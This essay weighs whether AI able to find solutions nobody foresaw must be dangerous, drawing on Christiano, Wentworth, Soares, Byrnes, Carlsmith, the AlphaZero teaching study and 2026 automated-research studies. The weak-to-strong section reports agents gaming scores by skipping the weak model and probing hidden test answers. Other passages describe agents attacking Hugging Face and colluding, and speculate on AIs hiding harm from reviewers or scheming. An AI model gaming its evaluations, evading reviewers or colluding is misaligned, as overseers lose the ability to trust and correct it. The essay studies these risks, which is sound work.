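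The case for expecting strong uncontainability is partly historical. People in the tenth century had the same brains as people in the twentieth, but could not have verified the best modern solutions to most of their problems. It would be odd if ours were the first generation with nothing comparable left to learn. The case against it is strongest in domains where people know the rules precisely. Chemists can be confident that no mixture of ordinary reagents will turn lead into gold, however clever the person or machine that proposes it. Large surprises in basic physics also seem somewhat unlikely, since if faster-than-light travel were possible, it would be harder to explain why no other civilisation has reached us. So a system might be strongly uncontainable in psychology but not in chemistry.

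### Recognising success and recognising harm

One clear demonstration may establish that a solution has the effect somebody wanted. Establishing that it is safe is harder, because none of its effects can be seriously harmful and nobody can list them all. Buyers of early air conditioners could feel within minutes that the machines worked. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons as the cooling fluid around 1930. Their engineers understood how the machines worked, but chemists did not warn until 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

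Repeated trials give limited evidence that a solution is safe. Suppose a solution causes a disaster with probability *p* on each run, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no disaster in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays above 5 per cent if *p* is below roughly 3/n. A thousand harmless runs are therefore compatible with an average of about one disaster every 350 runs. Even a million runs would not reveal a harm that appears only under conditions the trials never included.

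Scientists can usually live with this because they lose time and money when an experiment fails, but can try again. In the copy of his list on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky does not claim that any of its problems would defeat human scientists who had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He worries about the first critical try, when people first run a system that could kill them if it goes wrong. They cannot test that system by watching it run.

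Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, agrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that people must get the first critical try right, but denies that they can learn nothing from experiments beforehand. Researchers can build small models of the failures they fear and study them while a failure is still harmless. He thinks the greater danger is that nothing forces them to do so, since companies can probably build valuable products without solving the problem. Yudkowsky has since written that even with some safe trials on weaker systems, guessing the solution would be impossibly hard.

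Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about how much a trial on a weak system reveals about a strong one. People can recognise the harm early if a strong system fails in the same ways as weak ones, but if it fails only when it can get past its overseers, trials on weak systems resemble the thousand harmless runs.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Christiano also rejects Yudkowsky's claim that people could not check the output of an AI capable of a pivotal act, calling it "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He argues that in virtually every field of research and development, checking a solution is much easier than producing it.

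When readers asked for examples, he gave several from fields he knew. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to have it. A customer who can use a program, question its author and run good tests can judge it more easily than write it. Physicists needed far less effort to see that general relativity explained existing observations than Einstein needed to find the theory. Engineers can run experiments on a finished computer chip they could not have built. He thought the same was true of philosophy and AI safety research, though the evidence there was less objective.

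John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks this is badly wrong. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he asks readers to look at household objects such as their keyboard, carpet, water bottle and refrigerator. If he picked one at random and researched it deeply, he expects he would usually find faults that he had not noticed, that made his life worse, and that he would happily have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. He thinks delegating safety research to AI would go wrong in the same way, because people do not know what to pay attention to.

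Some readers replied with NP, the class of mathematical problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Wentworth answered that most practical problems are not in it, and gave examples:

- He cannot write down a test that a refrigerator passes only if it is the best one for him, because he does not fully know his own long-term values.
- He cannot tell from a single medical paper whether its main result is correct, though he can look for signs of bad statistics or invented data.
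- He cannot easily confirm that a contractor's code does what he wants and has no security holes, because stating precisely what he wants may take as much work as writing the code.

Another of his examples concerns a hundred workers who each make one part of a product that works only if every part does. If each part is sound 99 per cent of the time, the product works about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). When it fails, the chance that any given part, such as the yellow connector, was faulty is only about 1.6 per cent. The workers have seen the product run and still cannot tell whether their own parts were good.

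Other readers defended Christiano. One remarked that people who research popular products mostly find clever features the buyer had not noticed, and that anyone with enough time to study a product will think it could be improved. Another argued that careful reviewers can refuse whatever they cannot follow, so the dangerous cases are those where the reviewer is sure but wrong. People can also give an untrusted AI only tasks whose results are easy to check.

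Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree partly because they are comparing different things. Let *G* be the effort needed to produce a solution, *V* the effort needed to check it properly, and *B* the effort available for checking. Christiano's examples support the claim that *V* is much smaller than *G*, but safety requires *V* to be smaller than *B*. If a plan would take human researchers 100,000 years to produce and checking it is a thousand times easier, checking still takes a century. Christiano can therefore be right about nearly every existing field even if the plans Yudkowsky has in mind would take too much effort to check.

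The examples also differ in what people are checking for. Wentworth easily recognised that his refrigerator keeps food cold, but he missed its hidden faults. Most of Christiano's examples are about recognising success. Hidden faults in household goods are minor enough that people put up with them, so the refrigerator shows that such faults are common, but not that people would miss a catastrophic one if they spent a great deal of effort looking.

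Deliberate deception makes checking harder. One reader gave the example of Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years before one of them found the flaw, although Kempe was not trying to fool anybody. Christiano replied that someone who tries hard to make a computer chip that people will think is useful will usually make a useful one, because faking it is harder. If somebody did fake one, recognising a good argument that it was useless would again be easier than making the fake.

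This reply works best when people can test what matters, such as a chip's speed, and less well when harm is hidden. Suppose one plan in a hundred contains a serious hidden harm and reviewers catch 90 per cent of such plans. About one accepted plan in a thousand is then harmful, which may be tolerable for software. But the 90 per cent is an average over plans that nobody designed to get past the reviewers. An AI that knew what the reviewers tend to miss could choose its harmful plans from the other 10 per cent.

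Christiano agrees that such cases are possible. In the same post, he warns that an AI might tamper with people's sensors by exploiting facts so unfamiliar that people could study the plan for a very long time without noticing the tampering. He adds that some bad actions have no recognisable consequences for many years. He disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about timing, because he expects AI to speed up safety research considerably, using ideas people can still assess, before it becomes capable of plans like these.

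### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers the best protection against a dishonest author. When a system writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a small program checks that every step follows from the earlier ones and the accepted axioms. Checking the proof requires no insight and no trust in the author. A proof from an AI trying to deceive its readers is as good as one from an honest mathematician, provided the checking program has no bugs and the formal statement means what people think it means.

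This is why people could accept GPT-6 Astra's five Erdős results before they understood them all. Mathematicians do not yet understand its proof of problem 571 well, but they have no serious reason to doubt it. With a computer's help, they can recognise that the proof is correct as soon as they see it, but a human explanation of why the result is true may take much longer.

A proof in ordinary mathematical prose is an unchecked claim until someone translates it into a formal language or works through it by hand. Even many readers can miss an error, as they did for eleven years with Kempe's proof. OpenAI released its October 2026 proofs far faster than specialists can read them. Even if a proof is a hundred times easier to check than to find, the few qualified readers will run out of time if there are enough proofs.

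Machine-checked proof does not extend easily to plans for acting in the world. "No two different selections have the same total" is easy to state formally, whereas Wentworth has trouble stating what he wants from a refrigerator. A formal proof that a drug or a factory will do no harm would depend on assumptions about bodies, weather and people, and the checker would not test whether those assumptions are true. A tightly confined AI that reports only machine-checked proofs is trustworthy because people have to choose the theorem first, in exact terms, and that is also why nobody has found a way to save the world with it.

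### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess shows how much an explanation can help people understand a much stronger player's solution. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays better than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from it that human players lacked and teach them to four grandmasters.

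They first had to find the ideas inside the program. When AlphaZero looks ahead, it compares many possible sequences of moves. For each position in a sequence, its neural network produces a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues took the sequence it preferred and weaker ones it had considered, and searched for a list of weights *v* such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred sequence and z⁻ from a weaker one. Among the lists that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest total size, Σ|vᵢ|, which tends to make most of the weights zero. The result is a simple feature that AlphaZero's preferred play has more of, and they call it a concept. For features that AlphaZero tries to avoid, they reversed the inequality.

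Many of these concepts were familiar ideas or applied to a single position, so the team filtered them. They tried teaching each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in the relevant positions, and kept only those it could learn from examples, which removed 97.6 per cent. They then compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with as many from human games. They kept only the concepts they could reproduce better from the network's responses to AlphaZero's games than from its responses to human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts.

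Each grandmaster first attempted puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The counts below follow from the percentages Schut and colleagues report and the number of puzzles in each round.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
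|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though one by only a single puzzle, and Schut and colleagues describe the study as preliminary and small. No comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson in between, so the second set may have been easier for some of the four.

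The players' comments are direct evidence of what they could recognise. In one position, a grandmaster chose the natural move, developing a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first put the bishop elsewhere to provoke a pawn into advancing, then retreated it to that square. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea clever and explained how White could target the advanced pawn. The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles on that concept and later solved two of the four new ones.

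Explanation sometimes failed. With another concept, giving up material for space, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first round, though not all the reasons for it, but rejected AlphaZero's choice in the last round because Black could keep an extra pawn. Several times players mentioned the right move in their notes and then played something else. Schut and colleagues suspect that habits got in the way, since human players learn rules that AlphaZero never learned, such as bringing the king to safety early.

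In the peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) conclude that top human experts can learn knowledge unique to a machine. The experiment supports this for the concepts that passed the filters, but it can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the team deliberately kept only the concepts that could be taught. The grandmasters also had an honest teacher that they knew was stronger than them, in a game where nothing outside the board matters. Someone judging an AI's plan for a new technology might have neither advantage.

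### Anthropic's weak-to-strong study

A study from April 2026 comes closer to the case that worries Yudkowsky, because the AI was doing safety research. The problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, is to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one, as people might one day have to train AI smarter than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered,

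PGR = (s − w) / (c − w),

where *w* is the weak model's score, *c* is the score of the strong model when trained on correct answers, and *s* is its score when trained with the method under test. If the weak model gets 60 per cent, the strong one could get 80, and the method brings it to 75, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they could invent new methods while the humans tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test.

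The agents developed their methods on the task of judging chatbot answers, and a high score there did not guarantee success elsewhere. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline for coding. A second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's real training systems, it brought no significant improvement. The researchers could recognise these limits only by running the methods.

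The score also failed to separate good methods from cheating. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the weak model altogether. In another hack, an agent worked out hidden test answers by changing only one of its answers at a time and checking whether the score rose or fell. Wen and colleagues write that none of them had predicted these hacks. The researchers caught and disqualified the hacks by looking at how the agents had got their results. This was fairly easy because anyone who reads that an agent skipped the weak model can see the problem.

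Their experience with the honest methods supports Christiano. They write that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with those solutions would have, though they published no timings and knew the field well. One method they call "alien" works roughly like this. The strong model represents each training example as a point in a space where similar examples lie close together. The method ranks examples higher when their weak label agrees with those of their neighbours, adds a few other signals, and trains on the best half. The idea is unusual, but a specialist can follow it after a short explanation.

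Wen and colleagues do not expect this to last. If developers reward agents only for results, they expect methods that people struggle to verify to appear eventually, and they suggest training agents to keep their work legible. Anthropic calls the possible result an "alien science" and warns that models' ideas could also become corrupted in ways that are hard to catch. This is a forecast, and Wen and colleagues' own results contain no example of such a method. For now, the cheating is more informative, because it shows agents exploiting a scoring system without being asked to. It becomes dangerous once people can no longer understand the method and have to rely on the score.

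### Why solutions look obvious afterwards

Wen and colleagues call most of the agents' ideas intuitive and simple, but they also report that the agents succeeded in many directions where the researchers had expected failure. People often find a solution obvious after they have seen it, but this doesn't show that they could have foreseen it. Psychologists have known for half a century that people who have learned an outcome tend to overestimate how well they could have predicted it.

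*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper) describes the classic experiments on what is now called hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence giving the outcome, but each was given a different outcome, so three of them had false information. Everyone then estimated how probable each of the four outcomes had been, based on the passage.

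| Outcome of the war | Average estimate without knowing the outcome | Average estimate from those told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four different events, which gave 24 comparisons like these. In all 24, people who had read that an outcome happened rated it more probable, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reporting an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. The students who read that the Gurkhas had won found a Gurkha victory more predictable, even though the British had won.

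Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. According to one sentence in the passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, students who believed the British had won rated the sentence's relevance at 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Anyone who now reads about the warning signs at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack is in a similar position, because they already know which signs mattered.

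In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They overestimated what they would have known, and in a third experiment students overestimated what other people had known. Asking experts to set aside what they have learned is therefore a poor way to correct for hindsight.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page from a project that tracks replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat this work and two failures. The success was a 2021 study that repeated the second experiment with 890 people. A preregistered study from 2025 found that the original did not replicate well. The size of the effect is less certain than Fischhoff's figures suggest, and it may depend on the event and the people.

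The logical point does not depend on the exact size. A feeling that something was obvious supports the claim that it was foreseeable only if the feeling is more common for foreseeable solutions than for unforeseeable ones:

P(seems obvious | foreseeable) / P(seems obvious | not foreseeable) > 1.

If people find nearly every solution obvious once they understand it, the ratio is close to 1 and the feeling of obviousness is almost worthless as evidence. Patent courts have the same difficulty when they decide whether an invention was obvious at the time. Fischhoff's students, even those who did not know what had happened, at least had all the possible outcomes in front of them. Foreseeing a solution usually requires thinking of it first, which people who are shown the solution don't have to do.

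## Does the argument hold under each sense of "foreseen"?

"Unforeseen" has to mean the same thing in the usefulness premise and the danger premise, so the fair test is to judge both premises under each sense in turn.

Part of the answer follows from logic alone. Let X be the set of solutions that count as unforeseen in some sense. The usefulness premise is that every transformative task requires a solution from X, and the danger premise is that every system able to find solutions in X is dangerous by default. If X gets smaller, the usefulness premise becomes a stronger claim because it rules out more ways of doing the task, while the danger premise becomes a weaker claim because fewer systems can find anything in X. Leaving aside ideas that a tool supplied, switching from the designer or expert sense to the any-human sense shrinks X, which makes the danger premise easier to defend and the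 usefulness premise harder.

### Surprising the designers and the experts

In the designer sense, the usefulness premise is nearly a truism about delegating work. Barnett and Gillen contrast giving someone exact instructions for a cake with telling them to bake one and letting them work out the steps. Someone who asks an AI to cure cancer also leaves it to work out the steps. The premise would hold even for an AI that only applied textbook medicine, as long as its engineers did not know that medicine themselves.

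The danger premise is very weak under this sense of "foreseen". Stockfish's programmers usually can't predict its next move, and it has never hurt anyone. OpenAI's agents also surprised their makers, and they did harm when they broke into Hugging Face, but they could run commands on real computers. Danger seems to depend much more on what a system can access than on how surprising it is.

If "foreseen" means foreseen by experts, support for the usefulness premise depends on whether they must foresee the exact solution or only its type. If oncologists could work out the exact cure for a cancer in a few days, somebody would probably have tried it by now, but they may be much better at predicting the type of cure. In 2026, Chen and colleagues set AI agents to work on alignment failures. The agents beat researchers' ideas mostly by refining published techniques, and they cost about $4 an hour,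 while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. If cheap refinement on that scale could transform a field, transformative work may not need types of solution that experts would miss. Barnett and Gillen would answer that hard science also involves deciding which data are real and which experiment to run next.

The danger premise is a little stronger here than in the designer sense, but not in every field. GPT-6 Astra surprised mathematicians by disproving one of Erdős's conjectures, but this put nobody in danger. An AI that surprised virologists or computer security experts to the same degree could be dangerous.

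### Outdoing every human, and getting past every reviewer

Barnett and Gillen's examples of hard tasks include the Apollo Program, the Human Genome Project and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, all of which people accomplished. In the any-human sense, the usefulness premise therefore has little support unless it comes with a time limit. Yudkowsky's argument includes one, because the first group to build powerful AI must act before careless groups catch up. It may well be that no human could find a suitable plan within a year or two. But "unforeseen" then means little more than that people would take too long to find the plan, and they might still be able to follow a plan that would have taken them thirty years to devise.

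This move strengthens the danger premise somewhat, because a system that can do what no human could do in the time available is better than everyone at something. But chess programs have long been better than everyone at chess without being dangerous, so the premise also requires that the system excel at things that affect people's safety, such as persuasion or breaking into computers.

The danger premise is strongest in the recognition sense. If people cannot tell that a plan is harmful even when it is in front of them, they lose their last chance to refuse it. This matters even if the system has no bad aims, just as the engineers who introduced chlorofluorocarbons had none.

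The usefulness premise is hardest to judge in this sense, because the answer depends heavily on whether people may run trials. Doctors recognise most good drugs only after testing them, and medicine has still been extremely useful. If trials count, it is hard to name a great invention whose benefits people could not recognise. A pivotal act might not allow a trial, so Yudkowsky's claim that humans could not check one beforehand is more plausible than the same claim about new drugs, though it is still about plans nobody has seen.

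| Sense | Usefulness premise | Danger premise |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Very well supported, since people who delegate a hard task rarely expect the exact solution | Very weak, since chess programs surprise their makers all the time |
| Expert | Well supported for exact solutions, doubtful for types of solution | Weak in general, plausible in fields such as virology and hacking |
| Any-human | Weak without a time limit, plausible with a short one | Moderate, if the system outclasses people at something that affects their safety |
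| Recognition | Weak if people can run trials, open if they cannot | Strong, because people have no way left to refuse harmful plans |

No row has strong support in both columns. The closest are the expert sense applied to hard, dangerous fields and the recognition sense applied to plans that people must get right the first time.

### The charge of equivocation and the reply to it

A critic can now say that the argument equivocates, or persuades by using one word in two senses. Readers accept the usefulness premise because a cure for cancer would surely surprise somebody, and they accept the danger premise because nobody wants to carry out a plan that no one can check.

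Defenders have a good reply, which is that one ability produces both kinds of solution. They can restate the argument with an extra step:

1. Transformative tasks require solutions that experts could not have predicted.
2. Nobody can build a system able to find such solutions without also making it able to find plans whose harm people cannot recognise.
3. A system with that second ability is dangerous by default.
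4. Therefore a system able to do transformative tasks is dangerous by default.

This version is valid and makes each sense of "foreseen" explicit. Whether the argument succeeds now depends on step 2, the linking premise, which is a claim about how abilities combine in practice.

The best reason to believe it is Barnett and Gillen's point that a system good at getting past obstacles nobody listed can probably get past a safeguard too. A reviewer who might reject the next plan is one such obstacle.

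*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason that applies even if the AI isn't opposing anyone. It considers AI agents that do safety research and then estimate the probability that the next AI is secretly working against its makers. That estimate depends on what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The agents' work will therefore contain errors that nobody detects. Even correct results can be combined into a misleading estimate. Suppose ten tests would each miss a dangerous model 30 per cent of the time. If the tests are independent, all ten miss it about six times in a million. If they all fail in the same cases, all ten miss it 30 per cent of the time, and a reviewer who checks each test separately will find nothing wrong.

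The main evidence against the linking premise is that surprising work by current AI has been fairly easy to check. Wen and colleagues, for example, could follow their agents' unexpected methods and caught the cheating. Chen and colleagues required methods to be legible. Each agent described its method in advance, and an AI monitor rejected the method if the code differed from the description in any material way. The agents still beat the human ideas. However, the researchers in these studies chose problems where a score determines what works. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of automating research that lacks such a score.

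Also, checking a plan protects people only if the system submits it and waits for approval. OpenAI's agents did not submit the Hugging Face attack. A defender of the argument can reasonably say that the ability to act on an unexpected plan is already dangerous, even if any engineer would have recognised the plan as harmful.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to measure, across a series of increasingly able systems, how often experts fail to predict each system's solutions and how often reviewers miss harm in them. If the linking premise is true, the two rates should rise together, and training a system to produce only checkable work should greatly reduce its ability. If experts failed to predict more and more of the solutions while reviewers still caught nearly all the harm, that would be strong evidence against the premise. However, researchers would have to plant most of the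 harmful solutions themselves, and a powerful system might hide harm in ways that do not occur to them.

### An invented example

An example with invented numbers helps to separate the effect of foresight from the effect of recognition. Suppose that 1,000 plans would achieve some task. People foresaw 600 of them, of which 5 are harmful, and did not foresee the other 400, of which 20 are harmful. Reviewers catch 90 per cent of the harmful foreseen plans and 50 per cent of the harmful unforeseen ones. On average, 0.5 harmful foreseen plans and 10 harmful unforeseen plans get past review.

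If somebody picks a plan at random and submits it to the reviewers, the chance that it is harmful and passes is

(5 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 1.05 per cent.

The last column below supposes that people do this 100 times, independently, as they might over a long project.

| Policy | Chance that a random plan is harmful and passes | Chance of at least one such plan in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Consider every plan | 1.05% | 65% |
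| Consider only foreseen plans | 0.08% | 8% |
| Consider every plan, with reviewers who catch 90% of both kinds | 0.25% | 22% |

Allowing only foreseen plans works best in this example because foreseen plans are one-sixth as likely to be harmful (0.83 per cent against 5 per cent) and reviewers are one-fifth as likely to miss the harm in them. Better reviewing removes only the second difference, so reviewers would have to catch about 98 per cent of harmful unforeseen plans to do as well as a ban on them.

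The ban also rules out 400 plans that work, whereas better reviewing keeps every plan. If the usefulness premise is true, those 400 include all the plans that would transform the world, so the ban makes people safe by making the system much less useful.

The example assumes that unforeseen plans are more often harmful, which not everyone who fears AI would accept. For Bensinger, the danger is in the plans themselves, whoever predicted them. If 2.5 per cent of each kind are harmful, the risk with the original reviewers is 0.65 per cent for all plans and 0.25 per cent for foreseen ones, so the ban still helps. If reviewers instead catch 90 per cent of the harmful plans of both kinds, the risk is 0.25 per cent with or without the ban. So when both kinds are equally likely to be harmful, foresight matters only because people are better at judging what they expected.

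Random choice is the most generous assumption. A system trying to get a harmful plan through review could search for one of the ten or so that pass. The number of such plans would then matter more than their share, and both policies reduce that number, the ban to 0.5 and better reviewing to 2.5. If the linking premise is right, a more capable system would also find plans that reviewers are more likely to miss, and the 50 per cent would fall towards zero.

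### A version without foresight

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, reaches the same conclusion with an argument that does not mention what people foresee. He made the argument to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in late 2022. Karnofsky wrote up the exchange in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), and Soares reviewed the text.

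They agree that an AI is dangerous if it has the power to disempower people, pursues instrumental subgoals, and does not reliably avoid obviously dangerous actions such as releasing a bioweapon. They also agree that rewarding AI for ever more impressive results pushes it towards those subgoals, and probably teaches it to avoid dangerous actions only where its overseers would catch it.

They disagree about a much gentler, hypothetical kind of training that Karnofsky proposed. Developers train a language model about a thousand times larger than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to predict text, then use as few as ten rounds of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly as a particular safety researcher would. The two men agree that a perfect imitation of a decent researcher would be safe, because it would not release a bioweapon.

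Soares expects the imitation to go wrong before it becomes useful. Suppose the model is learning to predict a researcher, Alice, who studies a neural network by working out what each of its neurons does. Predicting that she will move on to the next neuron is easy. When she has finished them all, she has to decide what to do next, and her plan doesn't cover this. A model that has learned only surface patterns might predict that she will study the first neuron again. Soares argues that to predict her properly, the model has to pick up the habits she uses to decide, such as asking what she is really trying to achieve, keeping her options open and removing obstacles. These habits are instrumental subgoals, or close to them.

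Soares also thinks the model will learn these habits long before it learns to avoid dangerous actions reliably. Human writing is full of people pursuing subgoals, and a system that pursues them badly will detect that it is making no progress. Nothing similar corrects a flawed understanding of right and wrong. The model will correctly predict that Alice won't murder a stranger for money, but it would make the same prediction if she secretly wanted to conquer the world, because murdering strangers would be a poor way to do it. Soares was about 85 per cent confident in this view.

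Soares has replaced "beyond what people foresaw" with "beyond the patterns the system has learned". A solution that someone foresaw can still be beyond those patterns. For example, if a mathematician has proved a theorem and left the proof in a drawer, an AI that had never seen the proof would need the same habits to find it as it would if nobody had proved the theorem. The four senses of "foreseen" therefore make no difference to his argument, and the charge of equivocation does not apply.

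Karnofsky thinks Soares could be right but is much less sure. He suspects that a realistic amount of training could teach an AI to avoid egregiously bad actions, which is a much smaller task than teaching it good values. He gives more weight to the possibility that a system could be "dumb in many ways", reflect little on its goals and still do excellent safety research. A later reviewer on the same forum replied that this hope relies on the AI imitating people poorly, since a faithful copy of a person might do drastic things in drastic situations. The reviewer concluded that neither side had a decisive case.

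### What the research of 2026 shows

Karnofsky said Soares should change his mind if AI does really useful safety research and three other conditions hold. Its training must stay close to the methods of early 2023, it must still seem silly in important ways or show few signs of reflecting on its goals, and people must still be alive to notice. For the research to count, an AI would have to be the top contributor to a paper about as impressive as the weaker ones on a list of respected work, and the result should not look like a trick. Karnofsky said he would move towards Soares's view if AI were often the lead author of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* while nothing comparable appeared in safety research. Soares agreed that a clear signal was possible but was less hopeful, because people have often been excited by safety work that he thinks is obviously hopeless.

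The 2026 studies by Wen, Chen and their colleagues slightly support Karnofsky's position. The agents did useful work and needed little direction. Chen and colleagues gave the agents a researcher's idea to start from in 30 runs, which did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Each attempt also began in a fresh session, with a file recording what the agent had already tried. That left little room for the long reflection that Soares expects good research to require.

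On the other hand, a score guided the agents' next steps. Chen and colleagues found that the agents' range of ideas stayed flat or narrowed slightly while their scores rose, which looks more like careful tuning than the insights Soares has in mind. Developers also now use a great deal of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which is closer than Karnofsky's example to the training that both men considered dangerous. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents removed obstacles to a better score, which is the sort of behaviour Soares would predict.

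Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, helps explain why the studies don't settle the question. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety and brain researcher, divides progress into generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them. AlphaZero could improve without human games because its built-in rules detect checkmate and so select for it. A proof checker can do the selecting in mathematics. But mathematicians made progress for centuries without proof checkers because they could tell whether an idea made sense, and Byrnes thinks this kind of judgement works in any subject. Chen and colleagues' agents did not need such judgement because people had built the benchmarks that did the selecting. When the agents could improve their score on only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise.

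Byrnes also shows when surprising the designers becomes dangerous. He imagines a demigod called Ev who designed humans 100,000 years ago to pass on their genes. She chose their drives carefully, tested them in Africa, and came back in 2025 to find contraception and video games. She knew the design but did not foresee this, because humans had invented options that did not exist when she tested them. Stockfish never gives itself new options. A system that invents new options and runs for a long time without supervision supports the danger premise, in the designer sense, better than Stockfish does. Byrnes grants that AI developers, unlike Ev, can watch what they have made and intervene.

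Byrnes thinks that people who hope AI will solve the safety problem are often making a chicken-and-egg error. He is willing to assume that AI tools will make safety researchers perhaps 50 per cent more productive. But he argues that a tenfold gain needs AI that generates, selects and accumulates ideas by itself, which is the kind of AI that people need the safety research for. This is close to the linking premise. Byrnes is undecided about Soares's further claim that such an AI would start to reconsider its own goals, and calls it "neither fine-by-default nor doomed".

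### Useful systems that do not look for new means

Other writers question whether useful AI has to be this kind of system. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts describes "weak pseudo-agents" in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). These make an outcome more likely without searching for novel ways to achieve it. One could be a huge set of rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north", that together keep a house tidy. Because it doesn't search for ways to tidy, it would not discover a strange new one.

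Grace adds that customers may prefer such systems. Employers often choose people who follow the rules over people who advance the company in ways nobody expected. If strongly goal-directed AI tends to cause nasty surprises, buyers have a reason to want less of it. She still expects them to accept more of it than is good for everyone, because other people bear some of the harm.

This is a good argument about most of the economy, and Barnett and Gillen accept that plenty of paid work is safe to automate. It is less persuasive about curing cancer, because someone would have to write or train the rules for a laboratory that keeps running into new problems. Grace herself says we should not expect a system of reflexes to pursue its outcome reliably in novel circumstances.

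Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, accepts that AI must find new designs but denies that this takes an agent with broad goals. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) describes many AI services that each perform a bounded task, including developing new services, and that together could do whatever a general AI could do. One service might propose designs, another test them and another criticise them, while people decide what to build. If this works, the linking premise is false, because the services would together find designs that no expert had predicted, and none of them would have a reason to get a harmful plan past reviewers.

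Drexler warns that such services could empower bad actors and help people build dangerous agents, and he says that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need more study. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that should have worked separately cooperated, which is some evidence that he was too confident about how easily separate systems can be kept from colluding. Admittedly, those agents were working on the same kind of test with much the same aim, which is probably the easiest situation for collusion.

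### Research that people can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) accepts that people will use capable agents for research and asks which of the agents' results people could safely rely on. He sorts research by how people judge it. In some work, people only need to see whether a number goes up. In ordinary science, they judge experiments and their interpretation, and they have a good record because they can test predictions and check mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue, and disagreements last for generations.

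Safety research includes all of these. Carlsmith is optimistic about automating the experimental parts, and thinks a lot of automated experimental work could improve people's methods for judging the conceptual parts. He also has a lower target than Yudkowsky: AI that does safety research as well as the best human experts. People already judge work of that standard when other humans do it.

He sees a weakness in this comparison. People trust a colleague's work partly because they have reason to think the colleague is honestly trying, and they may have no such evidence about an AI. People also judge conceptual work badly even when the authors are honest. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the effective altruism community argued for ten years over whether to believe him or Christiano, both honest humans, and could not work out who was right.

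Carlsmith uses the name "If science then scheming" for the view that any AI doing serious science at the level of top humans would, by default, secretly work towards its own goals. He cites Soares and Yudkowsky as sources. He does not try to refute the view in detail, but he points out that it leads to strong predictions about how much science people can get from AI that does not scheme. Each useful result from such an AI counts against it. He also argues that a research field can have a distant goal without every worker in it having one. An AI that runs one experiment and reports the result may not need to care what happens next year.

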